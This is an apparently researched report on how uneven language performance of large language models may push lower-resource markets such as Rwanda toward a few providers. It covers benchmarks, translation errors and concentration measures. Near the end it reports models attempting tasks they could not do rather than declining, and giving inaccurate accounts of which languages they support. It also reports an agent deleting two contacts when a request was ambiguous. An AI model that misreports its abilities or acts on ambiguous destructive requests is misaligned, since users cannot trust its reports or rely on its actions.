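# Uneven Language Capability and Dependence on a Few AI Models in Non-English Markets

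## How could language tie a market to a few AI models?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and much machine translation, mostly work better in English than in other languages, and the gap is much larger for some models than for others. An organisation that needs a service in a language with little online text may therefore have fewer models to choose from. If many organisations in one country choose the same one or two suppliers for that reason, a single outage, systematic error or withdrawn contract could affect all of them at once. Any step in this reasoning could turn out to be false, and a case from Rwanda illustrates the steps.

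### Choosing a model for Kinyarwanda

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who have limited clinical training and are often the first to see a patient. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could answer these workers' questions. They recruited 101 workers, who recorded 5,609 usable clinical questions in Kinyarwanda, the country's main language. Five models answered, and senior Rwandan doctors scored a random sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and likelihood of harm.

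In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56, OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53 and OpenAI's o3-mini 4.49. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 averaged 4.16, and Meditron-70B, a medical model, 3.99. All five scored higher than the local doctors and nurses who answered the same questions. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's output was unusable. The other four averaged 0.15 points lower than in English but still scored higher than the doctors and nurses.

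A health ministry that wanted something better than its own clinicians' written advice had five models to choose from in English and four in Kinyarwanda. The Kinyarwanda count may be three, because in their cost analysis Rutunda and colleagues also exclude DeepSeek R1 as unable to work natively in the language, which would leave only models from Google and OpenAI. They do not explain the inconsistency. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a later study of the same data, lists Meditron as the only model without Kinyarwanda answers, so four is probably correct. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the scores are out of date, but a ministry would still face the same problem.

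Most of these systems are foundation models, large general-purpose models on which developers build many separate products. A service can use one through the interface of its provider, the company or body that supplies the model. The service sends text over the internet, pays by the token (a word or a piece of one), and must accept the provider's prices and any decision to change or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the model's trained parameters, or weights, the model is called open-weight, and engineers can instead download it and run it on their own machines. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines an arrangement between these two, in which a hosting company runs an open-weight model and sells access to it.

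Rutunda and colleagues accessed four of their models through APIs. Meditron was the only model the team controlled, and it could not write Kinyarwanda. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company, ran its own copy of Meditron on two processors in Google's cloud, so the team still relied on an American company's hardware.

### What makes a language lower-resource

A lower-resource language has little digital text, or little labelled data for training and testing models, however many people speak it. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) gives the example of Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but minimal presence on the sites where developers collect training text. Kinyarwanda has about 13 million native speakers. Its Wikipedia holds 3.6 megabytes of text, compared with 19,000 megabytes for English, according to Adelani's *Natural language processing for African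 languages* (2025).

High-quality data is also scarce, as Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) stresses, and a large volume of data can hide this. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) set out to build a program that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. Software could generate the million example messages in the specification within 130 seconds, but they were built from only 165 distinct phrases, and the project's own quality checks required 3,000. A non-speaker had drafted an earlier set with machine translation, and its sentences were grammatical but not ones a patient would say.

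Researchers often classify languages with a scheme from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts 2,485 languages into six classes by the amount of unlabelled text and the number of labelled datasets in each language. The paper uses the number of Wikipedia pages as a proxy for unlabelled text, and counts the labelled datasets in two large catalogues, LDC and ELRA.

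| Class | Name | Data situation | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually no text to train on | Dahalo, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
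| 4 | Underdogs | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Dominant online presence, heavy investment | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Kinyarwanda is in class 1, but the classes are a rough guide and depend on which catalogues are counted. When Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) added datasets from the public repository Hugging Face in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, 87 languages changed class, and Welsh moved from 1 to 3. They also point out that Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers and is in Google Translate, shares class 1 with Gorontalo, which has one million speakers and is not. Adelani proposes counting text from web crawls instead of Wikipedia, which moves Swahili from class 2 to 3 but leaves Kinyarwanda in class 1. In every version, the classes describe the supply of data, not how well a given model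 works.

### The argument as a chain

The argument from language to dependence has four links, and different evidence bears on each.

*Models differ by language.* The cross-lingual gap is the difference between a model's score in English and its score on the same tasks in another language. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), all five models had a gap, its size varied a good deal, and ranking the models by English score gave a different order from ranking them by gap. In *BabelArena* (2026), five frontier models (the most capable available at the time) completed fewer multi-step tasks in languages with fewer resources. This link would no longer hold if new models scored equally well across languages, or if the differences between models were caused by poor tests.

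*Fewer models are adequate.* The usable set is the group of models that reach a stated quality threshold for a given task in a given language. If q(m, L) is the score of model m in language L, and t is the threshold, then

U(L) = {m : q(m, L) ≥ t}.

The claim is that U(L) contains fewer models, and above all fewer providers, when L is a lower-resource language. This can happen even if every model loses the same amount of performance. With a threshold of 80, models scoring 90, 85 and 80 in English all pass, but if each loses five points, only two do. Unequal losses also affect which providers stay above the threshold. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether five models kept to the requested language in long pieces of writing. The models performed equally in class 5, similarly in classes 2 to 4, and clearly differently in classes 0 and 1. The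 claim would fail if as many independent providers passed the threshold in Lao, say, as in English. That can happen even when performance gaps are large, if the task is easy enough for a weakened model to do adequately.

*Deployments concentrate.* Concentration is the share of a market's use that goes to a few providers. Buyers may have only a few adequate models to choose from, but price, existing contracts and donor money also affect their choice. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme for African clinics that begins in Rwanda (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). A month later Anthropic announced a three-year agreement with the Rwandan government that covers health, education and access to its Claude models for state developers. Both providers are American, but there is no sign that performance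 in Kinyarwanda decided either deal. This step of the argument fails if use is no more concentrated in lower-resource markets than in English-speaking ones, even if concentration is high in both, because language would then not be adding to it.

*Concentration raises dependence and correlated failure.* Dependence means that a user cannot replace a provider quickly without a serious loss of quality or service. Failures are correlated when separate services fail at the same time more often than they would if they were independent. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and censorship, argues that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, control the available foundation models and the values trained into them for everyone else. The theory of correlated failure goes back to a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared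 scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. This last link in the argument could fail if services in a concentrated market can switch providers within days without a serious loss of quality or service, or if services on one model fail together no more often than services on different models.

### Measuring concentration

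Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

In a hypothetical market where five providers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. In another, where three providers hold 70, 25 and 5 percent, it is 4,900 + 625 + 25 = 5,550. Squaring gives larger shares more weight, so the leader in the second market accounts for 4,900 of the 5,550 points. Dividing 10,000, the value for a monopoly, by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same score, which is about 4.4 in the first market and 1.8 in the second.

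The U.S. Department of Justice's guide *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, following the 2023 merger guidelines. Both invented markets exceed that threshold. However, regulators set it to judge mergers, and for the question of language, how the two markets compare matters more than whether either counts as highly concentrated.

The index also depends on the unit being counted. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* reports an index of 0.202 for demand across a set of open-weight model families, which is 2,020 on the percentage scale. That index uses shares of models, and one provider may own several. If one company owned the two largest models in the first invented market, the index by provider would be 55² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 3,750 instead of 2,250. The provider is the right unit for assessing the risk of withdrawn access, but the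 right unit for shared errors may be the model, or an older model from which several others are derived.

### Concentration, dependence and correlated failure can come apart

A few models can hold a large share of a market without locking in their customers. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many different models, commonly use several models at once. Shares can also change quickly. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models (those whose weights are not public) processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, while by July 2026 closed models from the four leading American laboratories had 23%. The two figures cover different groups of companies, so they don't give the exact size of the fall, but they suggest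 that customers were not locked in. An application that already routes between models can also keep working when the largest provider fails.

If twenty hospitals of equal size were each tied to a different provider, the index would be only 500, and one provider's outage would stop one hospital. Yet every hospital might need a year to test and approve a replacement. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes a similar distinction between OpenRouter's customers, who can leave most easily, and large organisations with validated systems, which probably move more slowly. Language can add to the delay. In allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a column from Kigali's *New Times*, Carl Mabuka recalls looking for someone who could adapt a half-trained model to Kinyarwanda. He had two names, and both people were booked for the year. This is only one person's experience, but a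 ministry that had to change models quickly would need help from the same two people.

Different models can fail together even when no provider dominates the market and users can switch. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three competing companies, on 568 forecasting questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation arises because error is measured as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw.

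*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) generalises this problem, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. But if half the questions are easy, with a 2% error rate, and half are hard, with an 18% error rate, both will be wrong on 1.64%, even if their errors are independent within each group. A test of the last link has to account for differences in question difficulty before shared errors can be attributed to a shared model.

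### When no model is good enough

The chain assumes that at least one model clears the threshold. Where none does, some people may use no AI. Poor internet access makes this more likely, and *Towards Model as a Library* (2026) notes that many of the Africans who most need such tools have both weak connections and weak language coverage. Others will work in English or another large language. Joshi and colleagues warned in 2020 that missing technology could draw native speakers away from class 0 languages and towards class 5 languages. Neither outcome shows up in the HHI, which is calculated from shares among users and excludes everyone who gave up. If these outcomes are common, dependence should be worst somewhere in the middle, in languages where one or two models have only just become good enough, rather than rising steadily as resources fall.

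A service can also work through English without its users noticing. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned field study in two Rwandan districts, in which an AI tool translates recorded Kinyarwanda consultations and GPT-4 receives only the English text. With this setup, any model that works in English can be considered for the medical step, but the translation tool has to handle Kinyarwanda well. Rutunda and colleagues had already run into problems with translation. They began translating their questions with Digital Umuganda's tool, and linguists left only 586 of 2,784 translations unedited. The team switched to GPT-4o for the remaining 2,825, and the linguists left 2,711 unedited. A clinic that used GPT-4o for translation could choose its medical model freely and still depend on OpenAI for all the text that model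 receives.

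## How large are the gaps between languages, and can the measurements be trusted?

Published gaps between English and other languages range from almost nothing to more than 50 points out of 100. The largest gaps shrink a great deal once researchers correct mistakes in the tests. These mistakes also distort estimates of dependence on a few models. If a badly translated test lowers every model's Hindi score by ten points, some adequate models will appear unusable, and Hindi will seem to have fewer suppliers than it does.

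### How a multilingual benchmark is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. To extend one to a new language, developers most often translate the English tasks, but they can also adapt them to local conditions or ask native speakers to write new ones. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets. Counting each language in each dataset as a separate entry, it found that 56% of entries were translated from English, 36% were written natively and 8% were partially adapted.

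Translating a benchmark is cheap and gives each model the same problems in every language, so researchers can compare the scores directly. MMLU-ProX, a 2025 benchmark from Xuan and colleagues, used expert-reviewed machine translations to present exam questions in 29 languages, and newer benchmark papers still cite it as a precedent.

However, one wrong word in an answer key can make a task impossible to pass. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) describes a research task whose correct answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba. The Arabic version's answer key had the word for a lion cub instead, so a model that answered correctly would get no credit. Leaving too much in English causes the same problem. German chess players write a rook's move as Td5, which would be marked wrong if the answer key still had the English Rd5.

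Adapting a task means changing its content as well as its wording. For the Korean version of an English task about returning bottles on a road trip, reviewers replaced the American highways, units and deposit scheme with Korean ones. A Korean user is more likely to ask the new question, but it is no longer quite the same task, so the reviewers have to judge whether it is equally hard.

Tasks written by native speakers can cover problems that never come up in English. Kim, Uhlig and colleagues had programmers write 300 coding tasks in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Serbian, on problems such as text encoding and local conventions. When LILT (2026) introduced this benchmark in August, GPT-5.5 had the best score, 63.1%. The scoreboard on LILT's *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance* now covers 324 tasks and lists Claude Opus 5 first with 73.7%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash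 with 67.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 64.5%. GPT-5.4 scored only 31.9%, so newer models have improved quickly on this kind of work. But the tasks have no English equivalents, so the scores can't show how far these languages lag behind English. LILT also sells language services, including work by native speakers, so it benefits if buyers distrust cheaper tests.

A second LILT project does allow a comparison, because each task comes with an English translation. At a six-day event in July, LILT (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 83 volunteer-written coding tasks in 31 languages. The Chinese tasks had the lowest pass rate, at 22%. Since the volunteers were trying to write tasks the model would fail, this may only mean that the Chinese speakers wrote harder ones.

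Tests written by native speakers can also be flawed. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of IndicIFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions in Indian languages. The auditors flagged substantially more problems in the part written by native speakers than in the translated part. Some of the problems were in the scoring software, which failed to enforce certain rules or mishandled Indian scripts.

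### Seven agents in ten languages

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, one of the broadest recent comparisons, Meta researchers Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software instead of only answering questions. Each agent worked in a simulated phone whose email, calendar and other apps held an invented person's data. A task might be to save 13 apartments, calculate their average price and email the broker. A program compared the agent's actions with the required ones, and another AI model judged any free text.

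The tasks fall into four groups of 160: finding information, carrying out instructions, adapting to changes, and noticing when a request is ambiguous. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 translated them into Spanish, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Turkish, Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi. Seven models tried each task three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved at least once (pass@3).

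| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

Every model scored lower outside English, but the size of the gap is a poor basis for choosing a model. Gemini had the smallest gap, yet Claude scored higher in the ten non-English languages than any other model did in English.

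Allowing three attempts also makes the gap look smaller for some models. Claude's gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points when it had to succeed all three times. It could usually still find the solution outside English, but less reliably. Reliability matters because an assistant that sends an email or deletes a file may not get a second attempt.

The losses were heaviest in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi. When carrying out instructions, Claude solved 88.1% of tasks in English, 84.4% in Spanish and 70.0% in Japanese. Joshi and colleagues put Japanese and Mandarin in class 5, with English, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the losses. The least well supplied of the ten languages is Indonesian, in class 3, so the study gives no direct evidence about a language like Kinyarwanda, although Caciolai and colleagues expect the gap to be widest for the least well supplied languages.

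The gap also varied by type of task: Claude lost only 2.6 points on adapting to changes but 11.9 on ambiguous requests. In one ambiguous request, the user asked the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but the phone held two such contacts. In English, the singular doesn't match the two contacts, and Claude asked which one the user meant. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and need not mark the plural, and in all three languages Claude deleted both contacts.

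### How much of the gap belongs to the models

To find out why agents failed, Caciolai and colleagues compared Claude's failed runs with successful English runs of the same tasks. An AI system sorted the failures by cause, and five people who reviewed 140 of its decisions agreed with 128. The researchers estimated that Claude's errors accounted for 55% of the gap, faulty translation for 35% and mistaken grading for 10%. In one grading error, the judge rejected an answer for a misspelling that was not in it.

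These percentages describe individual failed runs, so they fit Claude's single-attempt gap of 14.0 points, about 8 of which would be due to the model itself. They fit the 9.1-point gap in the table less well, because a task lowers the pass@3 score only if all three attempts fail. Translation caused 59% of those failures and Claude only 33%, as expected given that a bad translation spoils every attempt while a model error may spoil just one. On the paper's headline measure, translation therefore probably explains more of Claude's gap than Claude's own errors do, although the paper attributes the gap mostly to the models.

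Unsolvable tasks cannot fully explain the largest gaps. The researchers estimate that bad translation made 6.4% of the task and language combinations unsolvable, which would lower any model's score by about 6.4 points at most. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B lost 18.4 points, so the other 12 must have had different causes, such as the model's own weakness or translations that made tasks confusing but still solvable.

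In a separate experiment, the single-attempt scores of Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 both fell by about four points when Qwen translated the tasks instead of Gemma, the better translator. Neither model did especially well on its own translations.

Some of the error classifications are also debatable. Caciolai and colleagues count the deleted contacts as a translation defect, but people who write in Mandarin often don't mark whether a noun is singular or plural, and an assistant for them has to handle that. Counting such cases against the model would raise its share of the errors.

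Bigger models did not close the gap between English and other languages. Among four versions of Qwen 3.5, the gap in single-attempt scores was 8.1 percentage points for the weakest and 12.7 for the strongest. However, the weakest version solved only about 18% of tasks in English, which limited how much lower its scores in other languages could be. As a share of the English score, the gap was about 45% for the weakest version and 40% for the strongest. The average score in the other ten languages rose from about 10% to 19% between those two versions, and for a buyer who needs a fixed minimum score, that rise matters more than the gap.

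### Mathematics in smaller languages

*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested languages with fewer resources. Its 18 languages include Hindi and Polish, but also Amharic, Chuvash and Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. Software translated 500 mathematics problems into each language, and native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked every translation. The checkers revised 14 of the Ukrainian translations and all 500 of the Kazakh ones. A benchmark that skips this check will therefore be much less accurate in some languages than in others.

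The researchers gave the problems to 27 models and weighted the harder ones more heavily. Scores in the other languages averaged 2.15 points lower than in four well-resourced languages. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish and 4.86 for Amharic and Chuvash. Languages in higher resource classes generally had higher scores (rank correlation 0.65). Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much less across languages than those for the smaller models.

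These gaps look small compared with the agents' gaps, but the set-up kept all the scores low. Models had one attempt and 2,000 tokens, and they often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. If a model fails most of the problems in a well-resourced language, its score can't fall much further in Amharic.

The team also tried telling models to reason in English and translating the problems back into a well-resourced language, but neither method helped most models much.

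### When the fault is in the test

MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages in 2022, and it became a standard test of multilingual reasoning. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on it. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French, even though French has far more training text than Swahili.

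Much of the French gap came from punctuation. French can write two thousand as 2.000, and the scoring program read this as 2. A better program raised GPT-5's French score by ten points. The translators had also made mistakes. In German, for example, they left out the "not" in a question about how many girls were not in the scouts. Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points in French. Together, the two fixes cut the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions, even though the English score also rose slightly. In Bengali, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the old program had not recognised Bengali numerals.

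The correction also introduces a bias. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong. They had Gemini retranslate these, and if models still failed, they repeated the process or reworded the question. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it could also remove questions that models got wrong because of a real weakness. The strongest models' near-perfect scores are therefore partly a product of the method. The problems are also now too easy to show differences between these models, and some may have been in the training data.

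Kim and colleagues made a similar correction to a machine-translated version of GAIA, which tests agents on research tasks that require web searches and reading files. Bilingual reviewers revised between 81% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the language. The team then ran GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on both versions in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. Scores were 10.9 to 32.7 points higher on the corrected version, and the average gap to English fell from 34 points to 13.

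All three authors work for LILT, which sells this kind of review. Their reviewers tried to keep the difficulty constant, but they rewrote only the translated tasks, which may have become easier than the English originals. The result is still plausible because a wrong answer key is clearly an error. Fixing a mismatch between question and answer changed whether Gemini passed in 68% of cases, compared with 41% for fixing clumsy style. Many tasks had several faults, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each.

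Machine translation distorts scores less on simpler tests. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine translations of four tests and found that scores differed by less than three points on average. These tests ask a model to choose between two or three answers, and a small translation error often doesn't change the right answer. Some differences were larger. Aya-101, an open-weight model for 101 languages, scored 94% on human translations of short stories into Burmese and 86% on machine translations.

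### Languages that tests leave out

Rajaee and colleagues then extended the four tests to as many as 198 languages. They found that the usual selections of languages overstate model performance in low-resource languages by up to four points and understate it in high-resource ones. Correcting this widens the gap, which is the opposite of what correcting translations does. The models in the study are several generations old, so the bias could be larger or smaller for current ones.

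Coverage is thin even for languages that appear in benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues count 219 languages, of which 48 appear in only one dataset each. (That is 22%, although the paper's abstract gives 36%.) If that dataset contains translation errors or was in a model's training data, there is no second dataset to check the result against.

The range of tasks tested is also narrow in the lower classes. Languages in class 5 typically have tests in 14 of the audit's 15 task categories, while those in classes 0 to 2 have tests in one to three. In class 0, more than half of the entries concern translation or sorting texts by topic or sentiment. Almost no safety tests exist outside the larger languages. A good score in a language with so few kinds of tests is weak evidence that a model could advise a patient or handle a benefits claim in that language.

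Developers fill few of these gaps. Caciolai and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, which describes the model's testing, reports no multilingual results. Outside tests take time, and the models may be out of date by the time the results appear. For example, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest agent in Meta's comparison, scores 57.2% on LILT's coding tasks, 16.5 points behind Claude Opus 5.

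### Is English the right yardstick?

Models don't always perform best in English, though measures of cross-lingual gaps assume they do. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, gave three models short puzzles in 12 languages. In one puzzle, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the model must say whether Mary deceived Lucy. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 82% in English. DeepSeek-V3 scored 93% in Italian and 75% in English. Grok-3 did about equally well in its five best languages, which included English.

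The researchers also tested native speakers, which few multilingual benchmarks do. In Japanese, people answered 98% of the questions correctly, while the models scored between 51% and 59%. Because people found the Japanese questions easy, bad translation can't explain the models' low scores. Greek was the next weakest language for all three models, which scored between 63% and 72%, while native speakers scored 94%. The models are old and the puzzles test one narrow skill, so the exact scores matter less than the method. With a human baseline, a buyer can see whether a model is good enough in Japanese without comparing it to English.

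### Which gaps survive correction

The two studies that corrected their tests give gaps before and after for the same models. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Test and language | Model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, French | GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics, Bengali | Gemma 3 27B | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| School mathematics, Telugu | GPT-5 Nano | 17.6 | 7.6 |
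| School mathematics, Swahili | GPT OSS 20B | 22.0 | 18.4 |
| Research tasks, German | GPT-5.4 | 19.4 | 3.1 |
| Research tasks, Hindi | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7 | 17.0 |
| Research tasks, Arabic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 30.3 |

On short problems with a definite answer, the strongest models have almost no gap left between languages. GPT-5 scored 98.4% in Swahili on the corrected questions, against 99.6% in English. Smaller models still do worse in languages with fewer resources. For GPT OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, correcting the questions cut the French gap from 13.2 points to 2.0 but left most of the Swahili gap. The bias in the correction method can't easily explain the remaining Swahili gap, because stronger models solved the same questions.

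The gaps are larger on agent tasks, even in languages with plenty of text. On the corrected research tasks, all three models scored lower in all five languages than in English. Arabic had the largest gap for every model, between 19 and 30 points, although it is in class 5. Part of the gap may have causes outside the models, since the reviewers left attached files in English and an agent that searches the web in Arabic may find less than one that searches in English.

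For classes 0 and 1, the evidence is too sparse to give a typical gap. PluraMath covers a few of these languages, but only in mathematics, and the scores are low throughout. The Rwandan study of health workers found only a small loss, and it avoided many of the problems of a translated test because its questions came from Kinyarwanda speakers. This is encouraging for clinical advice in Kinyarwanda, but it doesn't show how the same models would handle a tax form in Kinyarwanda or a clinical question in Lao. A ministry would have to test those uses itself, with its own speakers and a threshold it sets.

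## Are fewer models good enough in lower-resource languages?

A large average gap between English and another language does not by itself leave buyers with fewer suppliers. Suppose five models score 90, 88, 86, 84 and 82 in English, and each loses 20 points in Lao, so their Lao scores run from 70 down to 62. A Lao hospital that accepts a score of 60 can use all five, but one that needs 75 can use none. Only a threshold between 62 and 70 would rule out some models but not others. Equal losses therefore tend to leave buyers with either many suppliers or none. A market will depend on one or two models over a wide range of thresholds only if those models lose much less than their rivals.

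Some models lose more performance than others outside English. In the agent tests by Caciolai and colleagues, for example, Kimi 2.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.3 points in English but by only 0.8 in the other ten languages. In most of the lower-resource languages that researchers have tested, these differences leave fewer adequate models, mostly from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some languages have no adequate model. Others, such as Armenian, have several suppliers with similar scores, and small specialised systems sometimes beat the largest models.

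### Similar in English, far apart in African languages

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models on seven tasks, such as reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. The table gives each model's average score in English and in 14 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Kinyarwanda and Wolof.

| Model | English | African languages |
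|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 4 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 |
| Lugha-Llama 8B | 31.3 | 21.0 |

Four of these models score within 1.5 points of each other in English, so a buyer could reasonably choose among them on price. Their scores in the African languages span 23.5 points.

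With a threshold of 60, six models pass in English but only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash pass in the African languages. Lowering the threshold to 50 adds Gemma 3, but Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so there are still only two providers. At 70, five models pass in English and none in the African languages.

The number of providers is less certain than the number of models. Six models from three providers pass the 60 threshold in English, but the third provider is Meta, and something went wrong with the test of its model, Llama 4. It scored 11.2% on an English multiple-choice exam where random guessing would give about 25%, so it probably answered in a format that the scoring software could not read. Without Llama 4, Google and OpenAI supply all the passing models in both columns, so the African languages have fewer passing models but the same number of providers. The comparison also leaves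 out Anthropic and every Chinese developer.

Azime and colleagues also report results by region for Gemma 3, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o on two simpler tasks, identifying a text's language and its topic. The three models' averages differ by at most 3.4 points for western, northern and southern European languages, but by up to 16.1 points for African languages, where they range from 61.4 to 77.5. Newer models show a similar pattern.

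### Counting the usable set

In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee and colleagues tested one model from each of five providers, so a count of models is also a count of providers. Two were open-weight (Qwen 3.5 397B and Llama 4 Maverick), and the others were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most tasks covered 203 languages. The long writing task, in which models wrote texts such as an email asking a former professor for career advice, covered 141. A program named GlotLID then identified the language of each answer, and a model's score was the share of its answers in the requested language.

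All five models scored at or near the maximum in class 5, the best-resourced of the six language classes that Joshi and colleagues defined. In class 1, which includes Kinyarwanda, Claude and Gemini both scored 90.8%, GPT-5.4 88.3%, Llama 86.4% and Qwen 71.3%. In class 0, which has the least data, Gemini scored 89.3%, Claude 86.8%, Qwen 76.5%, GPT-5.4 73.9% and Llama 69.6%. How many models are good enough depends on how many stray answers a buyer will tolerate.

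| Minimum share in the requested language | Class 5 (6 languages) | Class 1 (68 languages) | Class 0 (14 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 85% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 2 | 0 |

In the middle row, a buyer who needs 85% can choose from five providers in Spanish but from an average of only two in the class 0 languages, which fits the argument about dependence well.

The zero in the last row is less convincing, because GlotLID makes mistakes. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on reference texts in known languages, it gave exactly the right label for only 90.0% of the class 0 samples. A model that always wrote in the right language might therefore score only about 90%, so Gemini's 89.3% may be close to perfect. But these mistakes affect all five models, so they can't easily explain why Llama was almost 20 points behind Gemini. Poor prompts are also an unlikely explanation,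 since the class 0 prompts for this task came out almost unchanged when translated back into English.

The test measures only whether a model keeps to a language, so a model can pass it while giving bad advice in recognisable Fon. GPT-5.4 had the best translation scores of the five models, both into and out of English, but came fourth in the class 0 writing task. Claude did best at writing working programs from instructions in other languages. Which models are usable therefore depends on the task. A clinic that needs one model both to translate records and to write letters can use only a model that is good enough at both, and there may be fewer of those than there are for either task alone.

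Smaller models performed much worse. In the same class 0 task, Llama 3.2 1B kept to the requested language 49% of the time and Qwen 2.5 3B only 21%. Both are open-weight models that can run on modest hardware, so the models that would free a buyer from an outside provider may fail in languages where the large commercial models still work.

### Wrong answers instead of refusals

Models often attempt work they cannot do, which makes it harder to tell which ones are usable. In several prompts, Mukherjee and colleagues told the models they could reply that they were unable to perform the task. On the short stories, conversations, translations and programming problems, the models still attempted more than 94% of requests in most cases, and often more than 98%, but far fewer of the answers were correct. In the two short writing tasks, only Llama and Qwen refused regularly.

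The models' descriptions of their own abilities were no more reliable. The researchers asked each model to list the languages it supported, using 20 wordings. GPT-5.4 listed 28 languages every time and 187 at least once. Llama listed 183 at least once, but only English every time. Gemini never listed more than 18, although it was the best of the five at keeping to the requested language in class 0. Llama also responded that it could not write or speak Welsh, then correctly translated a Welsh sentence.

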